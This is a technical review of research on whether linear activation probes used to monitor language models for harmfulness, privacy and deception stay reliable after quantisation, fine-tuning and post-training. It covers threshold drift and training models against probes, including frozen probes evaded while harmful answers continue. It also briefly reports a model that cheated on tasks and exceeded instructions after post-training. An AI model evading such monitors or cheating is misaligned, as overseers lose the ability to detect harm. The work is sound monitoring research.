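In the two-dimensional example, the class difference δ is 5w, where w = (0.8, 0.6) is the probe's direction. If the adapter adds −3w + 4u to it, where u = (−0.6, 0.8) is perpendicular to w, the new class difference is 2w + 4u, which is 4.47 units long and points 63 degrees away from w. The gap between the classes along w falls from 5 to 2. If the clouds keep their shape, the frozen probe's AUROC falls from 0.9998 to 0.921, while a refit probe would reach 0.999.

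If the adapter adds only the 4u, the class difference still turns, by 39 degrees, but the frozen probe performs as well as before because the difference's component along w is still 5. The probe gets worse only when the update also removes some of the signal along w.

### Twelve updates on two models

In June 2026, Evan Duan measured how often this happens, in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* The study used two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and four monitors:

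- Harmfulness: harmful and harmless prompts from a public dataset.
- Privacy: texts with and without personal information.
- Refusal-compliance: unsafe requests and safe ones that resemble them, from a test set called XSTest.
- High-stakes: synthetic prompts that put the same topics in high-stakes or low-stakes situations.

The probes read the last token of the prompt at six layers, from layer 4 to layer 24. For each combination of model, monitor and layer, Duan fitted five probes on different random subsets of the training data, then froze them.

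The twelve updates were five kinds of quantisation, three LoRA adapters, the same three adapters merged into the weights, and one QLoRA adapter. The LoRA adapters were trained on general instructions, safe behaviour, and rewriting text to remove personal information. The QLoRA adapter was trained only on safe behaviour. The design has 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 cells, of which 2,520 were completed. The other 360 needed quantised versions of Gemma that nobody had published.

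Before the main run, Duan defined a big drop as a fall of at least 0.05 in the frozen probe's AUROC, and an operational failure as a final AUROC below 0.70. Every probe started at 0.75 or higher.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.46% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.33% | 0% |
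| 8-bit weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.83% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.33% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.19% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning doesn't depend on the exact cutoff. With any cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07, quantisation caused big drops in fewer than 7% of cells, while each kind of fine-tuning caused them in more than 35%. Duan's plausible explanation is that quantisation is designed to reproduce the original model's outputs, which tends to preserve its activations too, while fine-tuning has no such constraint.

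Merging an adapter into the weights gives the same model, up to rounding, as running the adapter alongside them. The merged and unmerged versions had nearly identical results, so the damage comes from the training and not from how the developer serves the model.

All 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from eight trained adapters, four for each model, so the number of cells overstates the amount of independent evidence. When Duan retrained the safety adapter from different random seeds, the median change in AUROC varied by at most 0.024. But with only two models, both small, the 43% is not a reliable estimate for other models.

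Part of the difference between QLoRA and LoRA may also come from the training data, because the QLoRA row covers only safety training, while the LoRA rows average over three kinds of training. This makes the comparison less clear as support for Duan's conclusion that adapting a quantised model is especially damaging, since 4-bit quantisation alone did little harm.

### Why some monitors are more fragile

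The monitors differed almost as much as the updates:

| Monitor | Median baseline AUROC | Median change | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

These rates include the quantised models, which account for a third of the cells but only 16 of the big drops. After fine-tuning alone, at least 82% of the privacy cells and at least 50% of the harmfulness cells had a big drop, compared with 8% to 12% for refusal-compliance.

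Part of this spread comes from measuring the drop in AUROC, which changes little when a probe starts close to 1. If the scores follow bell curves, a probe that starts at 0.993 has to lose about 35% of its class separation before its AUROC falls by 0.05, compared with about 19% for a probe that starts at 0.848. Converting the medians the same way, the privacy probes kept about 69% of their separation, the harmfulness and high-stakes probes 88%, and the refusal-compliance probes 92%. The privacy probes are still the most fragile, but the other three types are close together.

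Duan offers two conjectures to explain the privacy result. One is that personal information is a fine detail of the text, which the model may encode along directions where activations vary little. Training could easily displace such directions. This would fit Emneby and colleagues' point that a fitted probe can put very large weights on low-variance directions, since a large weight would magnify any small displacement. But nobody measured these variances in Duan's models.

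The other conjecture is that the privacy probes got worse because two of the seven fine-tuning updates, the privacy adapter and its merged version, directly retrained how the models handle personal information. That can't be the whole explanation, because these probes also got worse under the other kinds of training. And although the safety adapter trained the models to refuse, the refusal-compliance probes barely changed.

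The name "refusal-compliance" is misleading here because XSTest's labels describe whether a request is safe, not whether the model refused it. This monitor and the harmfulness monitor therefore both detect unsafe requests, yet one had big drops in 8% of cells and the other in 36%. Even with the difference in baseline AUROC, this suggests that a probe's fragility depends on the prompts used to fit and test it as well as on the concept. The harmfulness probes were also much more stable under some updates than others, with their median AUROC falling by only 0.017 under the privacy adapter.

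The high-stakes monitor is the least informative about real use because its prompts come from templates. Leaving it out strengthens the main result, since the share of big drops rises to 48% for LoRA and 59% for QLoRA but stays below 3% for quantisation.

### How much information survives

To test whether fine-tuning had moved the signal or destroyed it, Duan fitted new probes on the updated models in 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC, so in most of these cells the information was still linearly readable, but the frozen probe used the wrong direction. A few cells may have lost information, since a median reveals little about the worst cases. Duan also repaired the old probes without any new labels.

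"Rotation" describes this change only approximately. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested frozen probes on small models as training continued, and the probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. The information was still intact, because a suitable linear transformation of the new activations, plus a constant, restored the old probes' performance in all nine cases. A pure rotation recovered only about half the drift, and the rest required stretching or skewing the space along roughly 16 to 64 directions.

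Training can also destroy the information. In another experiment, Dingeto trained a model to make its activations resemble reconstructions made from written explanations of those activations. Newly fitted probes also performed worse, so the information had disappeared from the activations. The model's perplexity stayed the same, so a developer can't rule out this loss by checking that the model still predicts text well.

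### Old features in new roles

A frozen probe can also fail when the model's basic features keep their directions. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

h ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + c

Each f is a fixed vector, often for a recognisable concept, each z is the strength of that feature, and c is a constant. For any one activation, nearly all the strengths are zero. The probe's score is then approximately

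z₁(w·f₁) + z₂(w·f₂) + … + w·c + b

If harmful prompts activate a feature with a large w·f before fine-tuning and a different feature with a w·f near zero afterward, their scores fall. The class difference points in a new direction because it now consists of different features.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning mostly works this way. They trained sparse autoencoders on six base models (models before any chat training) and applied them to the chat versions. The share of variation the autoencoders left unexplained rose by about 5% when the text changed from ordinary documents to chats, and by only another 2% to 3% when the model changed as well. The autoencoders therefore still described the chat models' activations fairly well.

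The set of active features had changed much more. Galichin and colleagues selected the tokens whose base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about one in seven. On those tokens, only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both.

They also studied refusal in Gemma-2-2B, identifying the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful prompts in the base model and in the chat model. Only five features were on both lists. A combination of the chat model's 64 features had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, and ablating it cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Using the base model's features instead left about 70% of responses safe.

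Some of this difference may come from where they read the activations. They used the last formatting token before the answer in the chat model, but a line break in the base model, which has no such token. Their 64 features also reconstruct the refusal direction only partly, so new features may also contribute to it.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) supports the conclusion about refusal. It reports that post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant, changes the refusal direction, and that the base model's direction has limited effect when used to steer the post-trained model. Neither study tested a frozen refusal probe, but their results make it doubtful that a refusal probe fitted on a base model would work on its chat version. A harmfulness probe is more likely to work, since Lee and colleagues found that base models already separate harmful from benign prompts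 well.

### Harmfulness directions during training

In an exploratory report, Maruyama and Pace traced when harmfulness directions move during the training of Olmo 3 7B. They used 39 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), from random initialisation to the finished assistant. At each checkpoint, they computed the difference between the mean layer 15 activations on harmful and harmless prompts, for seven categories of harm and for harm in general.

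Directions from nearby checkpoints were similar and fell into three blocks: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining, and post-training. The largest single change came during supervised fine-tuning, when the base model learns to imitate example dialogues. The directions then stayed much the same through preference training and in the final assistant. If the same holds for other models, a probe fitted before supervised fine-tuning is at the greatest risk of failing, while one fitted just after it is likely to keep working through the later stages.

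This is a prediction from cosines, because the report doesn't include the AUROC of a probe trained on one checkpoint and tested on another. The checkpoints are also unevenly spaced, so the biggest jump could partly reflect more training between those two checkpoints.

All seven categories and the average activation on harmless prompts moved at the same times. Maruyama and Pace conclude that training shifts the whole space rather than harmfulness in particular. Tsatsos reports similar evidence in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. After distillation, 38 control directions unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", had rotated about as much as the safety direction.

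Privacy was the outlier in Olmo too, where its direction was further from general harm than any other category's. Maruyama and Pace's privacy category consists of requests to violate someone's privacy, whereas Duan's privacy probes detect personal information in a text, so the two sets of results may not be related.

Maruyama and Pace also found a problem with using AUROC to measure such directions. On test prompts from the same datasets, the AUROC was already very high in the randomly initialised model, which cannot have learned anything about harm. The direction was picking up vocabulary. Word counts had also shown that vocabulary was a weakness of the prompts Lee and colleagues used.

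Post-training can also change how a feature affects behaviour. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared the pretrained model with the final one on transcripts cut off just before a misaligned action. The final model cheated on tasks and went beyond its instructions more often. Anthropic tried to trace this increase to individual features, but a given feature often influenced behaviour differently before and after post-training.

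The remark means that the same feature reading can go with different behaviour before and after training. It doesn't show that frozen probes failed, because those effects were measured by steering. Given the same text, the pretrained and final models had mostly similar readings along the directions for emotions, but not along those for careful work.

### When frozen probes survive

Lee and colleagues' frozen probes still ranked most cases correctly after harmful fine-tuning, and an older study had already found that such probes can still work afterward. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, one on ten harmful requests with compliant answers and the other on ten examples that gave the model a new identity. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average harmfulness of the answers rose from nearly 1 to about 4.5 in both versions.

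Probes fitted on the original model worked well in both fine-tuned versions from about layer 14, but got much worse after layer 19 in the version trained on harmful requests. In the version given a new identity, they performed almost as well as on the original model at every layer. Leong and colleagues also found that training on harmful requests had moved the activations for harmful prompts much further than those for harmless ones, while the identity training had moved both by about the same distance. This is consistent with the probe results, since a shift shared by both classes leaves the gap between them unchanged. Leong and colleagues didn't refit any probes, so it's unclear whether the signal in the upper layers had changed direction or weakened.

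Frozen probes can also keep working after much longer training. Tsatsos tested distilled models trained on 800,000 examples, and the frozen probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.010. In instruction-tuned models, it changed by −0.006 to +0.027. The size of the rotation didn't predict these changes. Reinforcement learning may change activations even less. In a preliminary test, activations before and after it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, so a frozen probe would have faced almost no rotation.

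Tsatsos fitted every probe on XSTest, the same prompts Duan used for the refusal-compliance monitor, and the probes hardly changed in either study. Small adapters did far more damage in Duan's other tests, but most of those failures involved privacy, which Tsatsos didn't test.

Token position may be another reason. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions, using probes that detect whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. The probes transferred with little loss on the text itself, but only partly at the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Duan's probes read the last token of a prompt in chat format, while Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of a prompt without chat formatting.

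If training mainly changes how a model turns a prompt into an answer, it should degrade response probes more than prompt probes. In the 12 cells where Duan compared the two, AUROC fell by 0.082 for response probes and 0.030 for prompt probes.

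## Updates that move scores past a fixed threshold

A frozen probe can rank cases as well as before and still misclassify more of them at a fixed threshold. If an update shifts the scores of harmful and benign cases by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same, but the threshold was chosen for the old scores. The probe then misses harmful cases it used to flag if scores fall, or flags benign cases it used to pass if they rise.

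### After harmful fine-tuning

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six models on 100 harmful examples, with three training runs per model. Afterward, the frozen probes' AUROC was between 0.750 and 0.995, but their accuracy at the old threshold was 0.60 or less in 49 of the 72 combinations of model, training run and probe depth.

They also measured how far the scores had moved by dividing the absolute change in the mean score on the same prompts by the standard deviation of the original scores. The further the scores had moved, the less accurate the old threshold was, with a rank correlation of −0.80.

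In the two-dimensional example, the original scores have a standard deviation of 2.69 with both classes pooled. Steering lowers every score by 3.2, or 1.19 standard deviations. Accuracy on equal numbers of harmful and benign cases falls from 0.994 to 0.62, but the AUROC doesn't change.

An accuracy of 0.60 could result from scores moving in either direction. The probe could be flagging 20% of harmful prompts and no benign ones, or every harmful prompt and 80% of the benign ones. A test of four of the models on 200 harmful and 100 benign prompts helps to distinguish these cases. Many of the probes classified about a third of those prompts correctly, as they would by calling everything benign, so they were missing nearly all the harmful ones.

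Lee and colleagues tested these probes on the same prompts they had fitted them on, which probably inflates the AUROC. They therefore repeated the test on Llama with new prompts. The frozen probes' AUROC ranged from 0.824 to 0.942, with the lowest only slightly above the 0.813 of a classifier based on word counts. Accuracy at the old threshold averaged 0.602 and ranged from 0.500 (chance) to 0.848.

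### After public model releases

Fine-tuning a model on harmful answers is an extreme update. Shire and Kim studied a more ordinary one, in which a developer replaces a model with a later public version and keeps the old probe.

They fitted each probe on 3,200 harmful and benign prompts, at the layer that best ranked harmful prompts above benign ones in a further 800. They then set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of a separate set of benign prompts. This threshold depends on very few prompts, since with 1,000 benign prompts it sits near the tenth-highest score. They therefore split the benign prompts randomly into one set for choosing the threshold and another for testing it, repeated this 1,000 times, and averaged the results.

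The study covered 16 updates in two groups. In the first group, six updates turned a base model into its chat version, and one replaced the base model Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. The second group had four new releases of chat models and five single steps of post-training, one of which also started from a base model. Shire and Kim tested two of the first group's updates on two datasets, so each group had nine cells, for a total of 18.

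In 10 cells, the false-positive rate at least doubled. In one it fell by more than half, and in the other seven it changed less than that. These eight cells show the range:

| Update | Change in false-positive rate | Recall before → after | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat | × 17.4 | 0.396 → 0.791 | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | × 6.8 | 0.413 → 0.681 | 0.920 → 0.921 |
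| OLMo-2-7B, supervised fine-tuning | × 5.9 | 0.710 → 0.898 | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | × 3.2 | 0.420 → 0.570 | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | × 1.6 | 0.371 → 0.427 | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, final post-training step | × 1.1 | 0.831 → 0.835 | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Tulu-3-8B, preference training | × 0.8 | 0.825 → 0.778 | 0.987 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.055 | 0.738 → 0.365 | 0.978 → 0.973 |

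In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. That is a ratio of about 15, but the table gives 17.4 because Shire and Kim averaged the ratio over the reshuffles. That cell also had the largest AUROC change of all 18, at only 0.0058.

The count of 10 depends partly on the cutoff. In four of those cells, the range that covers 95% of the reshuffles includes a ratio of 2, so they could easily have fallen just short of doubling. The Mistral result is much more certain, with a range of 10 to 33.

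The rate at least doubled in eight of the nine cells in the first group, but in only two of the nine in the second. One of those two was the step that started from a base model (OLMo's supervised fine-tuning). This would fit Maruyama and Pace's finding that harmfulness directions move most during supervised fine-tuning and change little afterward. But Shire and Kim also changed the prompt format. In the first group, both versions read raw text, while the chat models in the second group read prompts in their own chat format. In the OLMo row for supervised fine-tuning, the format changed along with the weights. The results therefore can't separate the effects of training and formatting.

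The LoRA adapters that Shire and Kim trained on Mistral-7B allow a more controlled comparison. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target with PKU-SafeRLHF, the safety dataset, and 1.6 times its target with the ordinary instructions in Alpaca. After 100 steps, the rates had fallen to 10.5 and 1.4 times the target.

So an update meant to make a model safer can reduce the threshold's reliability more than an ordinary update does. Shire and Kim suspect the cause is the shift towards the probe's harmful side described earlier, though they ran each kind of training only once.

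### What false alarms and missed cases cost

Recall also rose in all 10 cells where the false-positive rate at least doubled. The higher recall may not be a benefit if people have to review the flags.

Suppose a service receives a million benign prompts and 1,000 harmful ones a day, and its reviewers can read 10,000 flagged prompts a day, chosen at random. At the rates for Mistral before the update, the probe flags 10,100 benign prompts and 396 harmful ones, and the reviewers see about 377 of the harmful ones. After the update, it flags 151,200 benign prompts and 791 harmful ones, but the reviewers see only about 52 of the harmful ones.

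Reading the highest-scoring prompts first would avoid most of this loss, since the ranking has hardly changed. It wouldn't help a service that refuses flagged prompts automatically, because that service would now turn away 151,200 legitimate requests.

A fall in scores is harder to notice than a rise. When Mistral's chat model went from v0.1 to v0.2, the probe's recall fell from 0.738 to 0.365, and its false-positive rate fell by about 95%. A developer who tracked only false positives would think the probe had improved. This happened in one of 18 cells, and one case is too few to estimate how common it is.

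### The token position can change the direction

Whether scores rise or fall can depend on which tokens the probe reads. The results above come from activations averaged over a prompt's tokens. Shire and Kim repeated the second group's nine updates with probes that read only the last token of the formatted prompt. The false-positive rate no longer doubled in any of the nine, and fell by more than half in three.

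The update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, for example, left the rate almost unchanged when the probe averaged over tokens (× 1.03) but cut it to about a quarter when the probe used the last token (× 0.24). The repeat also used newly selected layers, so token position may not explain the whole difference. Lee and colleagues' probes also used the last token, and many missed nearly every harmful prompt after fine-tuning.

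Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast between positions in their study of web agents, *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*. They trained three chat models on harmless demonstrations of web navigation and tested them on simulated websites with harmful tasks, such as buying illegal goods or posting offensive messages. The models completed far more of these tasks after the training.

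They also fitted probes to distinguish harmful chat requests from benign ones and applied them to 70 harmful instructions for the web agents. A positive score means that the probe classes the input as harmful. These are the average scores after fine-tuning:

| Model | Harmful tasks completed before → after | Score averaged over the input | Score at the final token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24% → 62% | 6.14 | −4.87 |
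| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 27% → 54% | 3.93 | −6.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14% → 57% | 3.45 | −8.18 |

A monitor that read only the final token, with its threshold at zero, would have classed the average harmful instruction as benign, but one that averaged over the input would have classed it as harmful. Words such as "hacking tools" scored highly, so the models still represented the request's harmful content.

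This is weaker evidence about updates than it may seem, because Hahm and colleagues appear to have refit the probes on the fine-tuned agents' own activations instead of using frozen probes. They show the final-token score falling after fine-tuning in one example but give no averages for the original models.

The probes were also fitted on averages over whole inputs but applied to single tokens, so the final token might score low for every prompt, harmful or benign. Without the average scores for benign instructions at that position, we can't tell whether harmful instructions still scored higher.

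The final-token score can change a lot without any update to the weights. When Hahm and colleagues inserted a sentence about refusing harmful requests at the start of the agent's response, the average final-token score became positive in all three models, rising from −4.87 to 2.29 for Llama. A threshold set for one prompt format may therefore fail if the developer changes the format.

### Predicting the new false-positive rate

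Shire and Kim's method of shifting and rescaling the old benign scores, which they call the two-moment model, can be written as a formula. If the benign scores had mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ before the update and have μ₁ and σ₁ after it, the model replaces each old score x with

μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

This adjustment keeps the order of the scores and the shape of their distribution. The predicted false-positive rate is the share of adjusted scores at or above the old threshold.

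Suppose the benign scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.33, which 1% of them exceed. The model predicts these rates:

| New mean | New standard deviation | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.4% |
| 0 | 1.3 | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 8.0% |
| −0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5% |

In the last row, the probe raises more false alarms even though the average benign score falls, because the wider spread puts more benign scores above the threshold.

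The effect of a shift also depends on the target false-alarm rate. With a 5% target, the threshold would be 1.64, and raising the mean by 0.5 would increase the rate to 12.6%, or 2.5 times the target. With a 1% target, the same shift raises the rate to 3.4 times the target. A looser threshold therefore looks more stable when measured by ratios, and with a 5% target the rate at least doubled in only 5 of Shire and Kim's 18 cells. But the same shift adds 7.6 percentage points of false alarms at the looser threshold, compared with 2.4 at the stricter one.

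As an earlier section reported, the model predicted the rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of the 63 cells, but in only 77% (17 of 22) of those where the rate had changed appreciably. The typical error was about 6% across all 63 cells and 20% in those 22. The 90% is therefore partly due to the other 41 cells, where there was little change to predict.

The first group of updates, which includes Mistral's from base to chat, is a harder test because the rates moved more. Shire and Kim measured these updates at many layers, and the rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5 in 120 of the 156 cells. The model came within a factor of 1.5 of the new rate in 103 of those 120 cells, compared with 32 for shifting the scores without stretching them.

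The model can only be used to explain a change in the false-positive rate after the fact, because it requires the new scores of the same prompts whose rate it predicts. Anyone who has those scores can instead count how many reach the threshold.

### What AUROC and benign scores can detect

Shire and Kim also built a check for developers to run after an update. It needs the updated model and the benign prompts that set the original threshold, but no new labels. It treats the scores as bell curves and estimates how many times higher the false-positive rate is than before:

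[1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

where T is the old threshold. The check raises an alarm if the result is 2 or more, or 0.5 or less. They compared it with three alternatives:

- Duan's criteria, which call a probe stale if its AUROC has fallen by at least 0.05 or is below 0.70.
- A direct count of how many of the stored benign prompts now reach the threshold.
- A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which detects any difference between the distributions of old and new benign scores.

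The comparison used the same 156 cells from the first group of updates. A good check would flag the cells where the false-positive rate on other benign prompts had at least doubled or halved, and clear the rest.

| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Other cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

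The formula performed about as well as the direct count, so a developer who has the scores gains little from it. Both make mistakes because the stored prompts are only a sample. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flagged the most damaged cells, but it also flagged almost half of the others, because scores can change without affecting the few near the threshold.

AUROC does badly here partly because of how Shire and Kim defined damage. They defined it by the false-positive rate, which the other checks are designed to track and AUROC is not. AUROC has the advantage when harmful scores fall and benign ones stay put, because checks that use only benign prompts cannot register that change. The two-dimensional example shows both kinds of failure:

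| Change in scores | AUROC | False-positive rate | Recall | AUROC criteria | Benign-rate check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fall by 3.2 | 0.9998 | below 0.001 | 0.242 | No alarm | Alarm |
| All rise by 2 | 0.9998 | 0.309 | above 0.999 | No alarm | Alarm |
| Only harmful scores fall by 3.2 | 0.898 | 0.006 | 0.242 | Alarm | No alarm |
| Only harmful scores fall by 2.5 | 0.961 | 0.006 | 0.5 | No alarm | No alarm |

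In the last row, the probe misses half of the harmful cases and neither check detects the failure. To detect it, a developer has to run labelled harmful prompts through the updated model and count how many reach the old threshold. The AUROC criteria already require labelled harmful prompts, so anyone who can apply those criteria can also measure recall.

AUROC did change in some of the other experiments. It often fell by more than 0.05 in Duan's fine-tuned models, and probably did in the worst of Lee and colleagues' cells too, although none of them was below 0.70. In Shire and Kim's results, it fell by as much as 0.106 at layers they had not selected. Their LoRA adapters lowered it by a median of only about 0.009, compared with 0.037 in Duan's study. They could not explain this difference, because the models, data and amount of training all differed. The nearly constant AUROC they reported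 therefore depends on the updates and layers they chose.

Even a direct measurement of the false-positive rate applies only to the kind of benign prompts tested. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's false-positive rate rose by a factor of 1.17 on ordinary benign prompts and 2.18 on the safe prompts in XSTest, which are worded to sound dangerous.

Comparing the old and new models' activations without a probe can miss a change in how often the probe flags benign prompts, so that rate still needs to be measured. Shire and Kim compared Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B using centred kernel alignment, a common similarity measure on which 1 means that two models arrange the same prompts in the same way. The models scored at least 0.993 at every layer compared, yet the probe flagged about three times as many benign prompts after the update.

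## Training against the probe and training that changes beliefs

In the updates covered so far, any damage to a probe was accidental because the training didn't use the probe. But a developer can also train a model to lower the probe's score, which rewards any change that stops the probe from firing, whether or not the model behaves better. Training can also change what a model treats as wrong. A probe that detects when a model acts against its own standards may then stop firing even though the harmful behaviour continues.

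### Using a probe's score as the loss

In September 2026, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested whether probes alone could train a model to be safer. At each step of its method, called probe-guided fine-tuning, the model answers eight harmful and eight benign prompts, a probe scores every token of the answers, and the training adjusts a LoRA adapter to lower the scores.

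Let z = w·h + b be the probe's score, with positive values meaning harmful. Each token contributes a hinge loss of

max(0, 1 + z)

which is zero once z is −1 or lower, so that the token lies on the harmless side with some margin. The full loss is

average hinge loss + β × KL(original model ‖ fine-tuned model)

The second term, the KL anchor, measures how far the fine-tuned model's token probabilities have moved from the original's on ordinary instructions. It is meant to preserve the model's general abilities, because the hinge loss does not measure answer quality. The weight β was 4 or 16, depending on the model.

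The researchers compared three ways of treating the probe during training:

- Frozen: w and b never change.
- Continuously updated: after each step, the probe gets some more training on the current model's activations, starting from its existing weights.
- Retrained: after each step, the researchers discard the probe and fit a new one from scratch.

The harmfulness probes read layer 19. The researchers fitted and later refitted them on the same 750 harmful and 750 benign answers from a public dataset, so only the activations changed between fits. They trained two models that readily comply with harmful requests: an abliterated Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1, which never had safety training of this kind. A separate experiment used deception probes on layers 20 to 35 of Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model. The study tested both single linear probes and groups of 16 nonlinear probes,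 where a group flags a token if any of its probes fires.

### Why the frozen probes failed

Training against frozen harmfulness probes reduced the probe loss to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. Their average score on StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how useful an answer would be to someone with harmful aims, stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe.

The activations for harmful and benign answers had both moved in the direction −w, so harmful answers crossed the fixed boundary while remaining separable from benign ones. The geometry is the same as in steering, except that gradient descent produced the shift.

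In the two-dimensional example, where the threshold is 2.4, the hinge loss is zero for scores of 1.4 or less. Lowering every score by 5.5 moves the harmful mean from 4.9 to −0.6, and about 98% of harmful cases then have zero loss. Recall falls to 0.001, but the AUROC remains 0.9998. A shared shift like this is probably much easier to learn than a new way of answering harmful requests, and both can reduce the loss equally.

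Updating the probe removes the reward for a shared shift. If the threshold in the example also falls by 5.5, to −3.1, the harmful mean is again 2.5 above it, and the average harmful case has the same loss as before the shift. Training then has to lower the loss in some other way, such as by making the model write less harmful text.

### What the updated probes achieved

Continuously updated probes reduced harmful answers, and retrained ones gave similar results. Over the 50 training steps, both kinds of probe turned by up to about 90 degrees from their original direction. A probe that has turned that far has almost nothing in common with the original, so keeping the original as a monitor would make little sense.

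The resulting models also resisted abliteration. Removing refusal directions from them changed their StrongREJECT scores by between −0.03 and +0.07, while the same procedure raised the score of the standard Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76. This makes sense because explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the probe-trained models' answers to harmful requests, so there was little refusal behavior to remove.

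The models often reinterpreted a request as something harmless, or gave an answer that looked compliant but contained nothing usable, rather than refusing. Many answers, particularly from Mistral, were incoherent. When asked for a strategy for posting fake customer reviews, the probe-trained Llama wrote an introductory sentence and then counted from 1 to 61. Incoherent text is useless to an attacker, so it lowers the StrongREJECT score just as a refusal would. The models therefore became less harmful partly because they lost the ability to answer these requests coherently, even though they kept at least 95% of their original scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions.

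The honesty experiment went better. On MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, Qwen's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with single linear probes and to 0.75 with groups of linear probes. The answers remained coherent. For example, when told to write an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the trained model objected that the fossil evidence was overwhelming. The exact gains are uncertain because the test had only 100 prompts and the researchers selected the training step with the highest honesty score.

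The models trained with updated groups of probes also still had low StrongREJECT scores under two standard jailbreak attacks. But neither attack was adapted to the probe training, and earlier work has shown that deliberate optimisation can defeat activation monitors.

### Whether new probes still work

To find out whether training had hidden the monitored property, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the finished models. These are the AUROCs at the best layer for models trained with continuously updated probes:

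| Model and property | Original model | Trained against one linear probe | Trained against 16 nonlinear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

New probes also reached AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 on the harmfulness models trained against frozen probes. The harmful signal was therefore still present in these models, even though the original probe no longer detected anything.

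A conference abstract, *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (2026), reports the same pattern, but it appears to describe an earlier version of the same experiments, so it adds little independent support. According to the abstract, new probes separated harmful from benign activations at every layer. The September paper, however, reports that some later layers became harder to monitor when the probe was retrained from scratch at each step.

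Probe performance also depended on the test data. In the Mistral model trained against nonlinear probes, AUROC on the fine-tuning prompts fell from 0.97 to 0.91. On MASK, a new deception probe reached only 0.73 in the original Qwen model and 0.69 to 0.72 in the trained ones. So the probes were weakest on the test that had shown the improvement in honesty, although most of that weakness was present before training.

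These tests also differ from monitoring because the new probes were applied to answers that the trained models did not write. The answers came from existing datasets in the main test and from the original model in the test on the fine-tuning prompts. The results show that the trained models still represent harm in such answers, but not that a probe would detect harmful answers that the trained models themselves might still produce.

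### The debate over training on internals

Many people in AI safety think developers should never train a model this way. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called it "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. He argues, in a passage quoted in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), that developers need some way to detect when a model is misbehaving. If they use that method as a training signal, they teach the model to defeat it, and they lose it when they need it most. He concludes that they should train only on the model's final output.

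Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training*, disagrees with treating this as a fixed rule. All training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason why that stand-in can use outputs but not activations. Some goals may be easier to specify using activations, such as getting a model to behave well for the right reasons rather than only because it recognised a test. He also doubts that interpretability is yet reliable enough to serve as the final check that Mowshowitz wants to protect. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) also tentatively argues for more openness to such training, while accepting that it partly rewards misbehaviour that is harder to detect.

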